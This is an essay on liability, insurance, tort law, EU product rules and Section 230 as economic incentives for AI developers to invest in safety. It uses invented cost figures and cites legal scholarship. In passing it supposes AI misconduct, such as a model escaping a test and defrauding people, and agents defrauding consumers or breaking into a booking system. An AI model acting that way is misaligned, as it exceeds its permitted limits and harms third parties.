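# Liability, insurance and regulation as incentives for AI safety

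## Why a developer may not pay for safety that society would want

Liability, insurance and regulation are ways of making a company pay for the risks it creates for other people. In AI, they apply mainly to developers, which train the models, and deployers, which build the models into a service or use them. Both earn money from capable systems, but some of the harm those systems can do falls on people who never bought anything from either, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attack with AI-written malware or the residents of a city whose power grid fails. If nobody can make the company pay for that harm, it has less reason to spend money preventing it. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in the context of pollution and road accidents, and the debate about AI draws heavily on their work.

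An external risk, or externality, is the expected harm (its size multiplied by its probability) that an activity imposes on people other than its owners and customers, and that its owners do not pay for. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) calls external risk the primary market failure in AI, because developers and their customers capture most of the benefit of more capable systems while most of the risk falls on third parties who had no choice. Internalising the risk means making whoever creates it bear its expected cost.

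Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, prepared to sell shares in October 2026. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) points out that about 30% of the prospectus covers risks, including catastrophes, lost jobs and rogue AI agents, but only as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti wants a second document that counts the losses to everyone else. Leaving them out is hardly a lapse, because a prospectus exists to inform investors, but it shows that a company has to count only its own losses unless someone makes it count other people's.

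### How much safety is worth buying

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the standard model. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and H the harm if the accident happens. More spending makes the accident less likely, though each further dollar helps less than the one before. Society wants the x that minimises

x + p(x)H,

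the cost of precaution plus the expected harm. At that point the last dollar of care removes exactly one dollar of expected harm, or in symbols −p′(x)H = 1. Some risk usually remains, because beyond that point precautions cost more than the harm they prevent.

An unregulated firm counts only the losses L that the accident would cause the firm itself, such as wrecked equipment or departing customers, so it minimises x + p(x)L. If L is smaller than H, the firm spends too little on safety, and if L is zero it spends nothing.

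Suppose a developer's system has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of harm to outsiders, and a safeguard costing $30 million a year would cut that chance to 1%.

| Yearly cost | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | $0 | $30 million |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $200 million | $100 million |
| Total for society | $200 million | $130 million |
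| Total for a firm that pays for none of the harm | $0 | $30 million |

The safeguard costs $30 million a year and cuts the annual risk of a $10 billion harm by one percentage point, which saves society an expected $100 million a year. A firm that isn't liable for the harm saves nothing, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. The firm would buy the safeguard if it stood to lose more than $3 billion of the $10 billion, because it would then save more than $30 million a year in expected losses. If the safeguard cost $60 million a year, society would still gain from it, but the firm would buy it only if it stood to lose more than $6 billion.

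The example so far concerns the care level, which is how carefully a firm does something. The activity level is how much of it the firm does, such as how many powerful models a developer trains or how many customers it serves with them. Shavell (1980) developed this distinction in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. It matters because careful firms still cause harm. Even with the safeguard in place, the invented system does $100 million of expected harm a year. Suppose the developer and its customers together gain $80 million a year from the system after their own costs. Society would be $20 million a year better off if the developer switched it off, but a developer that pays for none of the harm keeps it running. Whether a lawsuit can correct this depends on whether careful firms also have to pay for the harm they cause, which is the main difference between strict liability and negligence.

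Shavell's basic model assumes that the people at risk are strangers to the firm and cannot protect themselves, which fits the city with the failed power grid well enough. It also assumes that H is a sum of money, which is harder to apply to some of the harms AI could cause. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No court could award damages for extinction. In such cases, the rule still implies that a larger H calls for more care, but it does not give a figure that anyone should trust.

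### The reasons a firm already has

In practice L is rarely zero, and AI companies do spend money on safety that no law requires, partly for commercial reasons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models in 2025, when most such measures were voluntary.

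Customers avoid products they can tell are dangerous. Shavell models this using the "full price", which is the market price plus the accident losses a buyer expects to bear. When buyers can see how risky each firm's product is, they choose the lowest full price, and firms take the socially best level of care even without liability. When buyers know only the average risk across the industry, a safer firm cannot charge more, and in the model no firm spends anything on care. If buyers also underestimate the average risk, they buy too much of the product.

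Parts of the AI market are close to the favourable case. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of hallucination, in which a model presents invented claims as fact. Users notice it, public benchmarks measure it, and a firm that fixed it would take business from its rivals. This kind of safety work is hard to distinguish from improving the product. Business customers are in a worse position, because they may build a model deep into their operations without being able to predict what it will do there.

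Competition can even lead firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over an access fee. Each agency adds its own safety training and competes for customers. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, damage the agency's reputation or lead to penalties. The agencies generally overspend relative to what would maximise their joint profit because an agency with lower accident costs can take sales from the others. The supplier may spend too little because the fee captures only part of the value of its safety work to the agencies. The model covers lower-impact errors,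 not catastrophes, and counts harm to third parties only if it imposes a cost on a firm.

That limit applies to most of the private motives. Product harm, meaning harm to a user or customer, directly reduces the developer's sales. Victims of third-party harm neither bought nor used the system, so they have no purchases to withhold. The firm still bears some of that harm through its reputation, but only to the extent that customers hear about it and care. Customers do sometimes react to things that have not injured them. For example, Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could lead customers to delay or drop purchases. But there is no reason to expect the business a firm would lose after injuring strangers to match the harm.

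Employees are different because many of them care about strangers. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher quit while lawyers were working on the company's share listing, warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, backed the warning while stressing that current models pose little risk. Samuel Marks, another research lead, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept pushing ahead. Talented staff are expensive to lose, so their concerns give a developer a financial reason to reduce the harms that customers have least reason to care about. This incentive is crude, because the cost of a resignation does not rise and fall with p(x)H, and Marks's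 remark suggests that people can share the worry and stay.

Developers may also fear an accident that discredits the whole industry. Trout cites as a precedent the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which brought a public and regulatory backlash against every American nuclear operator, careful or not. This motive does extend to large third-party harms, but all firms share the industry's reputation, so each has a reason to leave the expense of protecting it to the others. In the invented example, suppose that the accident would also cost the industry $5 billion in lost business, spread evenly over five developers. The safeguard would save the industry $50 million a year, well above its price, but the developer that has to buy it would save only $10 million of that, so it would not buy the safeguard.

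Trout concludes that AI companies neglect rare catastrophes in particular, and that the race for market share makes this worse, because for a start-up quickly spending its investors' money, falling behind is a more immediate threat than a lawsuit over an unlikely disaster. The evidence is suggestive, and includes press reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted society to give safety research more priority or much more. Fewer of the experts chose "much more" when the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. The survey also measured opinions about priorities rather than spending, and Trout works for a company that insures AI risks. The theoretical argument is stronger than this evidence, since customers reward safety they can see but have little reason to pay for protecting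 strangers from rare events.

### Safety research that rivals can copy

Apart from external risk, developers may invest too little in safety because the results of safety research spread to other companies. Weil describes this research as a public good, since one company's use of an idea doesn't stop another from using it, and a company that applies one has trouble keeping it secret. Markets tend to underfund public goods because whoever pays for them gets only part of the benefit.

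Liability does little to make a developer fund safety research that other developers can also use. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a $150 million research project would yield a method that ten developers could use, each cutting the expected harm from its systems by $100 million. Society would gain $1 billion from the method. But even if every developer had to pay for all the harm it causes, one that funded the project alone would save only $100 million, $50 million less than it spent, so it would do better to wait for another to do the work. Liability would still make the method worth more to each of the ten and so give them more reason to fund it jointly, but it would not settle who pays. Weil suggests funding such research through prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy, and adds that a winner-take-all race between labs may distort choices in ways that neither problem fully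 captures.

Much safety work is an impure public good, meaning that it benefits everyone but also gives its provider a private benefit. Training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it less likely to produce abuse and more pleasant to use, and Trout notes that companies have refined the technique extensively. Exploratory work, such as the search for AI systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees, gives companies less to sell. It also requires a large upfront investment, and rivals can copy it if it succeeds. Trout therefore infers, from general economics rather than companies' accounts, that companies undersupply such work.

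Both problems can affect the same safety work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that a company checks its AI agents' output too little when it bears only a fraction of the social cost of their failures. The paper recommends strict liability and compulsory insurance to raise that fraction. But checking also produces tools and knowledge that other companies can use. Liability would not pay a company for the failures its tools prevent elsewhere, so companies would still check less than society would want.

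### Four ways to put a price on the risk

Lawsuits come after harm, when a court decides whether the company must pay damages and how much. Insurance replaces that uncertain future bill with a premium, which an insurer sets before anything has gone wrong. Regulators write safety rules in advance and set the fines for breaking them, within limits that legislators set. A company can be fined even if no one gets hurt. Governments and large companies that buy AI systems can demand safety measures before they sign, and a developer that refuses loses the contract.

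Liability, insurance, a fine or the loss of a contract could each give the developer enough reason to adopt the $30 million safeguard, if going without it would then cost the developer more than $30 million a year. If the developer were certain to be held liable for the full $10 billion loss, the safeguard would be worth $100 million a year to it. The saving would be the same if an insurer covered the whole loss and charged $200 million a year without the safeguard and $100 million with it, provided the insurer could check that the safeguard was in place. A fine of $40 million a year would be enough if the regulator always caught the omission, and losing a contract that brings in $40 million of profit would also be enough.

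A court also needs to know whom to hold liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that an externality "can be internalised only if it can be traced to an actor", which is harder when an AI agent has placed dozens of orders with other firms before anyone checks. Tracing is one of several practical matters that affect the choice between liability and regulation. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) names four: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, the first favours liability, because a developer usually knows its own model better than any agency does. The second and third favour rules that apply beforehand, because a $10 billion accident could exceed the developer's assets and its victims might never find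 out whose model was involved.

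## How tort law puts a price on AI harm

A tort is a civil wrong for which an injured person can sue for money. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law that judges have built up case by case, and it applies to AI developers without any new statute. It gives developers a reason to prevent harm only to the extent that victims can win in court. In the most common kind of claim, negligence, a victim has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is a kind for which courts award money.

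### The steps of a claim, and where AI cases stall

Suppose a patient is hurt when criminals shut down a hospital's computers with malware that an AI model helped them write. In a negligence claim against the model's developer, duty is the easiest step. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone whose body or property it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it.

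The law gives much less protection against pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or property damage. A caterer that loses orders because a hospital it supplies is closed would probably have no claim. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. Under existing negligence doctrine, the consumer gets nothing from the developer, and neither, generally, does someone who suffers only emotional harm. To allow such claims, Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

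To show breach, the patient has to identify something a reasonable developer would have done differently, which is hard when neither side can fully explain why a model behaved as it did. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many tort scholars therefore think negligence will ordinarily be infeasible to prove. Ramakrishnan is less pessimistic about flagrant cases, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, because such behaviour suggests the developer's records will contain evidence of carelessness. Searching for that evidence still costs money, which lowers settlements and deters some victims from suing. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule that would let a jury infer carelessness from clearly flawed behaviour alone.

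Causation is another problem. Even if the patient finds out whose model the criminals used, the developer can blame the company that fine-tuned the model, the company that hosted it and, above all, the criminals. Courts have traditionally treated a third party's crime as an intervening cause that frees the defendant from liability. The modern trend, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, is to do so only if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies publish warnings about misuse of their own models, so they will have difficulty calling that misuse unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable crimes, and states could split over AI in the same way.

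An injured patient can readily prove damage, but this requirement is a barrier to claims over harms such as election interference, where no individual has an injury that a court could value.

All these obstacles lower the price of harm. The $30 million safeguard from the previous section halves the risk of a $10 billion accident, which prevents $100 million of expected harm a year. Suppose the developer had to pay only when victims proved that its system hurt them, and they succeeded one time in four. The safeguard would then save the developer $25 million a year, less than it costs. It would be worth buying only if victims succeeded more than 30% of the time.

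### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand gave negligence its best-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. A defendant is careless if

B < pL,

where B is the burden of a precaution, p the probability of the accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. L here is the victims' loss, which Shavell's model calls H.

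Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the test should compare the cost of a precaution (B) with the reduction in expected harm (pL), not with the whole of it. Suppose expected harm is $200 million a year and a safeguard would cut it by $100 million. If the safeguard costs $30 million, a developer that leaves it out is negligent. Comparing B with the full $200 million would wrongly make a developer negligent for leaving out a safeguard that cost $150 million and prevented the same $100 million of harm.

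Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. The table shows what the developer can expect to pay each year, assuming it has enough money and victims always prove their case.

| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $30 million |
| Negligence | $200 million | $30 million |
| Strict liability | $200 million | $130 million |

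Under either form of liability, the developer saves money by buying the safeguard. The $200 million in the negligence row covers all the accidents, although half of them would have happened even with the safeguard. If a court made a careless developer pay only for the accidents it could have prevented, the developer would owe $100 million, which is still enough to make the safeguard worth buying. Proof is a bigger problem, because victims must show that the safeguard would more likely than not have saved them, and a safeguard that stops exactly half of all accidents gives them only a 50% probability. They would need evidence about their own accident, such as logs showing that the safeguard would have blocked the attack.

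### What negligence leaves out

After the developer buys the safeguard, the system still causes $100 million of expected harm a year, which is more than the $80 million that the developer and its customers gain from it. If the developer collects that whole gain through its prices, it will keep the system running under negligence, because it pays for none of the remaining harm. Under strict liability, it would pay for all the harm, lose $20 million a year and switch the system off.

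A court could ask whether running the system was itself careless, but courts seldom ask that kind of question. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares the problem to driving an SUV. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people, which would be hard for it to determine. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence can reach further, for example to a developer that carelessly gives a highly dangerous model to the wrong customer, even if the model has no defect. How far judges would second-guess a decision to release a model at all is untested.

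Negligence also gives developers little reason to look for precautions that nobody has tried. Suppose $10 million of research has a one-in-five chance of finding a way to halve the remaining $100 million of yearly harm. The expected saving is $10 million a year, so under strict liability the research pays for itself in about a year. Under negligence, a developer that already takes reasonable care saves nothing. It might even be worse off if the research succeeded, because courts could then expect it to use the new method.

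In practice, courts look to industry custom. Judges and juries seldom know enough to apply the Hand formula to a training method, but expert witnesses can tell them what other developers do. Van der Merwe and colleagues say courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Following these standards is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most of the industry did not use them. But radios were cheap and already on sale. Weil argues that a developer that completes the standard fine-tuning, testing and evaluations before release would probably escape liability for a scam carried out with its model, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

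Negligence liability could also discourage companies from investigating risks, because a developer that records what it finds creates evidence that a plaintiff can later use to show that it knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying in AI because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to investigate, counting investigations as evidence of care, or using strict liability for certain risks. Strict liability would help because a victim would not need to show what the developer knew, although the records could still help prove causation.

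### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

American law has two established routes to strict liability. The first covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes these as unusual activities that carry a high risk even when people take reasonable care. The second, products liability, makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective products.

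Products liability is less strict than it sounds. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that since the late 1990s the leading guidance for American judges has been to assess design defects by weighing a product's risks against its usefulness. A claim that a model lacked a safeguard is a claim about its design, so the court would ask much the same question as in a negligence case. It is also unclear whether AI counts as a product. Ramakrishnan found that no state court had clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Products liability would in any case not cover harm from models that a company uses internally or that thieves steal, Ramakrishnan notes.

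In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes treating frontier AI like abnormally dangerous activities, with strict liability for harm and punitive damages for near misses. Strict liability would give developers a reason to use what they know about their own models. Weil also expects it to be easier to apply than negligence, because courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

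Existing doctrine does not fit this proposal well. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and typically refuse to impose this kind of liability on a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. A plaintiff might argue that a model customers reach over the internet never leaves the developer's control, but could not argue this about a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download.

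A deeper disagreement concerns benefits to outsiders. Suppose the system that earns $80 million and does $100 million of harm a year also brings $50 million a year of benefits to people who pay nothing for it, such as readers of research done with its help. Society now gains $30 million a year from the system, but strict liability would shut it down because the developer cannot charge for those benefits. Ramakrishnan gives negligence a qualified defence because it lets courts count outsiders' benefits when they decide what was reasonable. Weil would instead pay for the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. A subsidy of more than $20 million a year would keep this system running. Weil's solution is more precise if a government can tell which systems deserve the money. Negligence requires no subsidies, but it protects every careful developer, including one whose system does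 more harm than good.

Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law of either kind as a way to fill the gap until proper regulation arrives, and as a supplement afterwards. Tort law develops slowly, because a case can take years and most claims settle without a ruling that would guide later cases. They also warn of something like the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who has overestimated the prize. The companies most willing to release a risky model will tend to be those that have underestimated its danger, and the threat of damages does little to correct that mistake. Weil replies that legislatures can announce the liability rule in advance, and that compulsory insurance would involve an insurer who judges the risk more cautiously. Regulators would have to estimate the same risks before anything had gone wrong, and with less knowledge than the developer.

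I find neither reply decisive on the winner's curse, since an insurer also needs some way to measure the danger.

Geistfeld objects to strict liability because many accident victims already have health insurance. If the developer's liability insurance covers the same injuries, the public pays for cover twice, in health premiums and in the price of AI products. Strict liability could therefore make AI safer and still leave the people it protects worse off, if the extra safety is worth less than the extra insurance costs. This argument is strongest when the victims are also customers, because bystanders who buy nothing from the developer don't pay the higher price. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* defends strict liability for physical harm if, among other conditions, the remaining risk is insurable. It proposes a federal scheme similar to workers' compensation, with fixed benefits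 in place of lawsuits, but reaches a different conclusion about financial and legal AI.

### When a user does the harm

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that a developer should face liability if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people, but objects to liability for what customers do. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody would sue a power company because a criminal used electricity. Ball expects AI to become a similar foundation for everything else. Courts limit liability to foreseeable harm, but intelligence is involved in almost everything people do, so almost any misuse of it is foreseeable.

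Ball also worries that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. When the Chinese start-up Monica built an agent called Manus on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for an injured American, however small its part in the harm. In Ball's view, developers of open-weight models would face something close to strict liability, because a plaintiff could always point to protections that are possible only when a company keeps its model on its own servers, and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards. Ball prefers a voluntary system in which private bodies certify developers, who receive a safe harbour from misuse claims in return.

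The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks because a phone company can do little to stop a fraud without listening to calls, whereas AI developers already monitor for misuse and train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Ball's own list of what good governance should encourage includes both practices. Weil similarly contrasts AI with guns, arguing that nobody knows how to make a gun that works for self-defence but not for murder, while developers can make a model less useful to criminals without ruining it for everyone else.

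Ball also suggests that contracts between AI companies and their customers could settle who bears which risks. A reader's comment on the Hyperdimensional essay points out that an injured bystander hasn't signed any such contract. If the careless developer doesn't bear the loss, the bystander does, even though the developer is usually the one who could have prevented it.

Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money paid out in tort cases, compared with 85% in the American programme for vaccine injuries. But a developer's incentive depends on how much it pays, not on how much of that reaches the victim. High legal costs weaken the incentive mainly by discouraging victims from suing.

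### Who in the supply chain ends up paying

The company that loses a lawsuit may not be the one that bears the cost. Tsoy models a language-model supplier and the travel agencies that buy from it. In the basic model the agencies bear all the accident costs, but an extension makes the supplier liable too. If the law only shifts part of the agencies' existing liability to the supplier, the supplier raises its access fees to match, and safety spending and profits do not change.

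New liability, on top of what the agencies already owe, does change safety spending, but it can push in either direction. In the model, the supplier's added cost per unit of output is

a_p + b_p / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the supplier's safety training and k the agency's, while ρ and β describe how well the supplier's training carries over to the agency's task and how quickly training reduces accidents. The b_p part shrinks with more training. The a_p part is a cost that no amount of training can remove. Safety spending rises and falls with the product

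(1 − a − a_p − w)(b + b_p),

where a and b are the corresponding costs that the agencies already bear, w is the cost of running the model, and 1 is the most that any consumer would pay. The second bracket is the incentive to avoid accidents. The first reflects how profitable the business is, and so how much output there is to protect.

Suppose a + w is 0.5 and b is 0.01, so their product is 0.005. New liability with b_p = 0.005 and no unavoidable part raises the product by half, to 0.0075. If the same liability also brings an unavoidable cost of 0.2, the product is only 0.0045, and the companies spend less on safety than they did before the new liability. Liability therefore does more good when it covers harm that developers can prevent.

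Like the original model, Tsoy's extension leaves out catastrophes. It also assumes that the companies account for the risk when they bargain over fees. Where that assumption holds, it somewhat weakens Ball's worry about deep pockets, since a supplier that expects lawsuits over its customers' conduct can charge them for it. But a developer that gives its model away has no fee to raise, and a higher fee cannot recover the cost of an accident that nobody expected.

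### What liability did in other industries

No one has yet measured the effect of tort liability on AI safety, so the best evidence comes from older industries. Most of it concerns innovation rather than accidents. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers with different expected liability costs. Higher costs were associated with more product innovation when they were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. At the sample average, liability raised research and development intensity by 15%. The effect was stronger for research into products than into manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. Because the firms also differed in many other ways, this is weaker evidence than a study of a sudden change in the law would provide.

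Galasso and Luo (2022) studied such a shock in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*. Around 1990, after the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implant. Large suppliers became wary of selling materials for any kind of implant. After the lawsuits, implant patenting fell by about 36% relative to patenting of other medical devices, while the suppliers' own polymer patenting did not change significantly. In 1998 Congress shielded most suppliers of implant materials from liability.

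Like those polymers, a foundation model is a general-purpose input that other companies build into their products. But implants were a tiny market for the polymer suppliers, who could abandon it at little cost, while an AI developer that stopped selling to other businesses would lose much of its revenue. Developers would more likely withdraw from particular uses, such as medicine, where the risk of a lawsuit was high compared with the sales.

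Two other studies by Galasso and Luo suggest the opposite. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) examines the period after news broke in late 2009 that CT scanners had given patients far too much radiation, including more than 200 people at one Los Angeles hospital. Patents and new products in radiation scanning increased relative to other medical devices, particularly for technology that reduced the risk. However, the news changed how dangerous people thought the scanners were, and hospitals may have wanted safer ones for reasons other than lawsuits. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), which studies liability more directly, found that medical-device patenting fell when American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. This suggests that holding businesses liable for the technology they use can create demand for safer versions of it, which would matter for companies that deploy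 AI.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has legislated to address the problem of proof. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers products that companies put on the market after that date. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

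A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. An outsider's involvement does not reduce the company's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm, as when a hacker exploits a security flaw.

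Under the directive, bystanders can claim as well as customers, but only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes pure economic loss, and property or data that people use only for work. Liability is not fully strict, because the product must be less safe than people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. This test is more demanding than industry custom, but where the defence applies, manufacturers still don't pay for harm from dangers that were unknown at the time.

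In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. A business that loses money because of someone else's AI system therefore still depends on its contracts and on the ordinary fault rules of whichever member state's law applies.

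## Section 230 and First Amendment defences in the United States

A victim who can prove every element of a tort claim against an AI developer may still lose in an American court, because the developer has two possible defences that do not depend on how careful it was. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops people from suing an online service over what someone else published on it. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, also limits private lawsuits, because a court that orders damages for speech is using state power against the speaker. If either defence succeeds, the developer pays only its legal fees.

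### The three-part test in Section 230

To claim Section 230 immunity, a defendant must show that it provides or uses an "interactive computer service" (such as a website), that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the disputed information, and that the information came from another "information content provider". Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* lists these requirements in its account of a case about Instagram.

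A chatbot on a website easily meets the first condition. A model that people download and run on their own computers may not, since the statute's definition refers to giving many users access to a server.

Most of the dispute over AI concerns the third condition. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that people get over the internet. The same information can have several providers, and Section 230 does not protect any of them from liability for it.

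Read literally, "in part" could cover every website, because they all help their users post. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, narrowed the phrase in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The company required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it filtered listings by the answers. The court held that a service helps develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Fair-housing groups could therefore sue over the compulsory questions and the filters, but not over a blank box for further comments, although some users had filled it with discriminatory demands.

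### One false accusation in four kinds of output

If a local newspaper wrongly reports that a roofer was convicted of fraud when he was acquitted, a search engine that quotes the report has a strong defence, because the newspaper supplied the falsehood and the roofer can sue the newspaper. Clumsy excerpts do not necessarily remove the protection. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), another appeals court protected Google after a search result ran a man's name together with words from a different case about indecency with a child.

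A model that repeats the mistake when summarising the article is in a similar position. But if the newspaper had correctly reported the acquittal and the model's summary had changed it to a conviction, the model would have supplied the only unlawful part, and the developer should lose its protection under the material-contribution test.

The Section 230 defence is weakest when the model writes the answer itself. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) contrasts voice assistants that retrieve fixed answers with generative models, whose original text "feels authored, although no human wrote it". If someone asks whether a roofer is honest and the model invents a conviction, no other provider supplied the accusation. The defence would be stronger if a rival roofer had typed in the accusation and asked the model to turn it into a leaflet.

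An agent's action may fall outside Section 230. If the agent emails a false warning to a roofer's customers, the dispute is still about information. If it breaks into the roofer's booking system and cancels jobs, the roofer is suing over an intrusion, so the claim does not treat the developer as a publisher. The roofer would still have to establish who was responsible for the intrusion. Techdirt's *Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, applying the federal hacking statute, attributed an agent's access to a computer to a person rather than to the agent, and adds that it is difficult to work out which person.

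### Does a model create its answers or rearrange other people's words?

Section 230 gives some support to the view that a model only rearranges content. Its definition of an interactive computer service covers software that analyses, digests, organises or translates content, and a summary is a kind of digest. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter add that a generative tool's output depends on the user's input, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer interviewed by Fortune (2025), expects courts to extend Section 230 as far as possible, and notes that some have protected companies whose algorithms are "content neutral".

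The magazine Reason quotes Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, as saying that a service loses immunity if it helps create the content, so Section 230 would be no defence when ChatGPT helps create it. But the magazine also asks whether developers are responsible for answers they cannot predict, and whether the chatbot itself might count as the separate provider of that content.

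The unpredictability of a model's output is a poor reason for immunity. It bears on whether the developer was negligent, but Section 230's definition of an "information content provider" does not require foresight. The definition also covers only a "person or entity", and software is probably neither. The law professor Eugene Volokh points out that immunity for a model's libels would leave the victim with nobody to sue. In an ordinary Section 230 case, the victim can sue whoever wrote the post.

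Holding the developer responsible does not excuse the user. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that xAI sued a man for allegedly using its chatbot, Grok, to generate child sexual abuse material, while other plaintiffs were suing xAI on the theory that the company was responsible. Both could be responsible, because Section 230 allows for several providers of the same content.

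### Is the output speech, and whose?

A defendant raising a First Amendment defence must first show that the output is speech. The Supreme Court protected video games in 2011 because they communicate ideas, as books and films do, and a chatbot's answers seem to do the same. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state limits on how social media companies moderate posts, the Court reasoned that selecting and arranging other people's posts can also be expressive. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a company leaves a language model to decide which posts are hateful and should be removed.

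If AI output is speech, it could belong to the developer, whose training and instructions shape it, or to the user who asked for it. The First Amendment also protects listeners, who have a right to receive speech regardless of who produced it.

A developer that claims the output as its own speech weakens its Section 230 defence, which requires the information to come from someone else. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody* to treat TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression, and so denied them Section 230 protection. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), features that lose Section 230 protection because they are the company's own expression should gain First Amendment protection instead. But it reports that an August 2026 order by Judge Edward Davila, which denied motions for a preliminary injunction,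 called this into question. A company could therefore lose both defences. A First Amendment defence based on listeners' rights is safer, because the company does not have to claim the output as its own speech.

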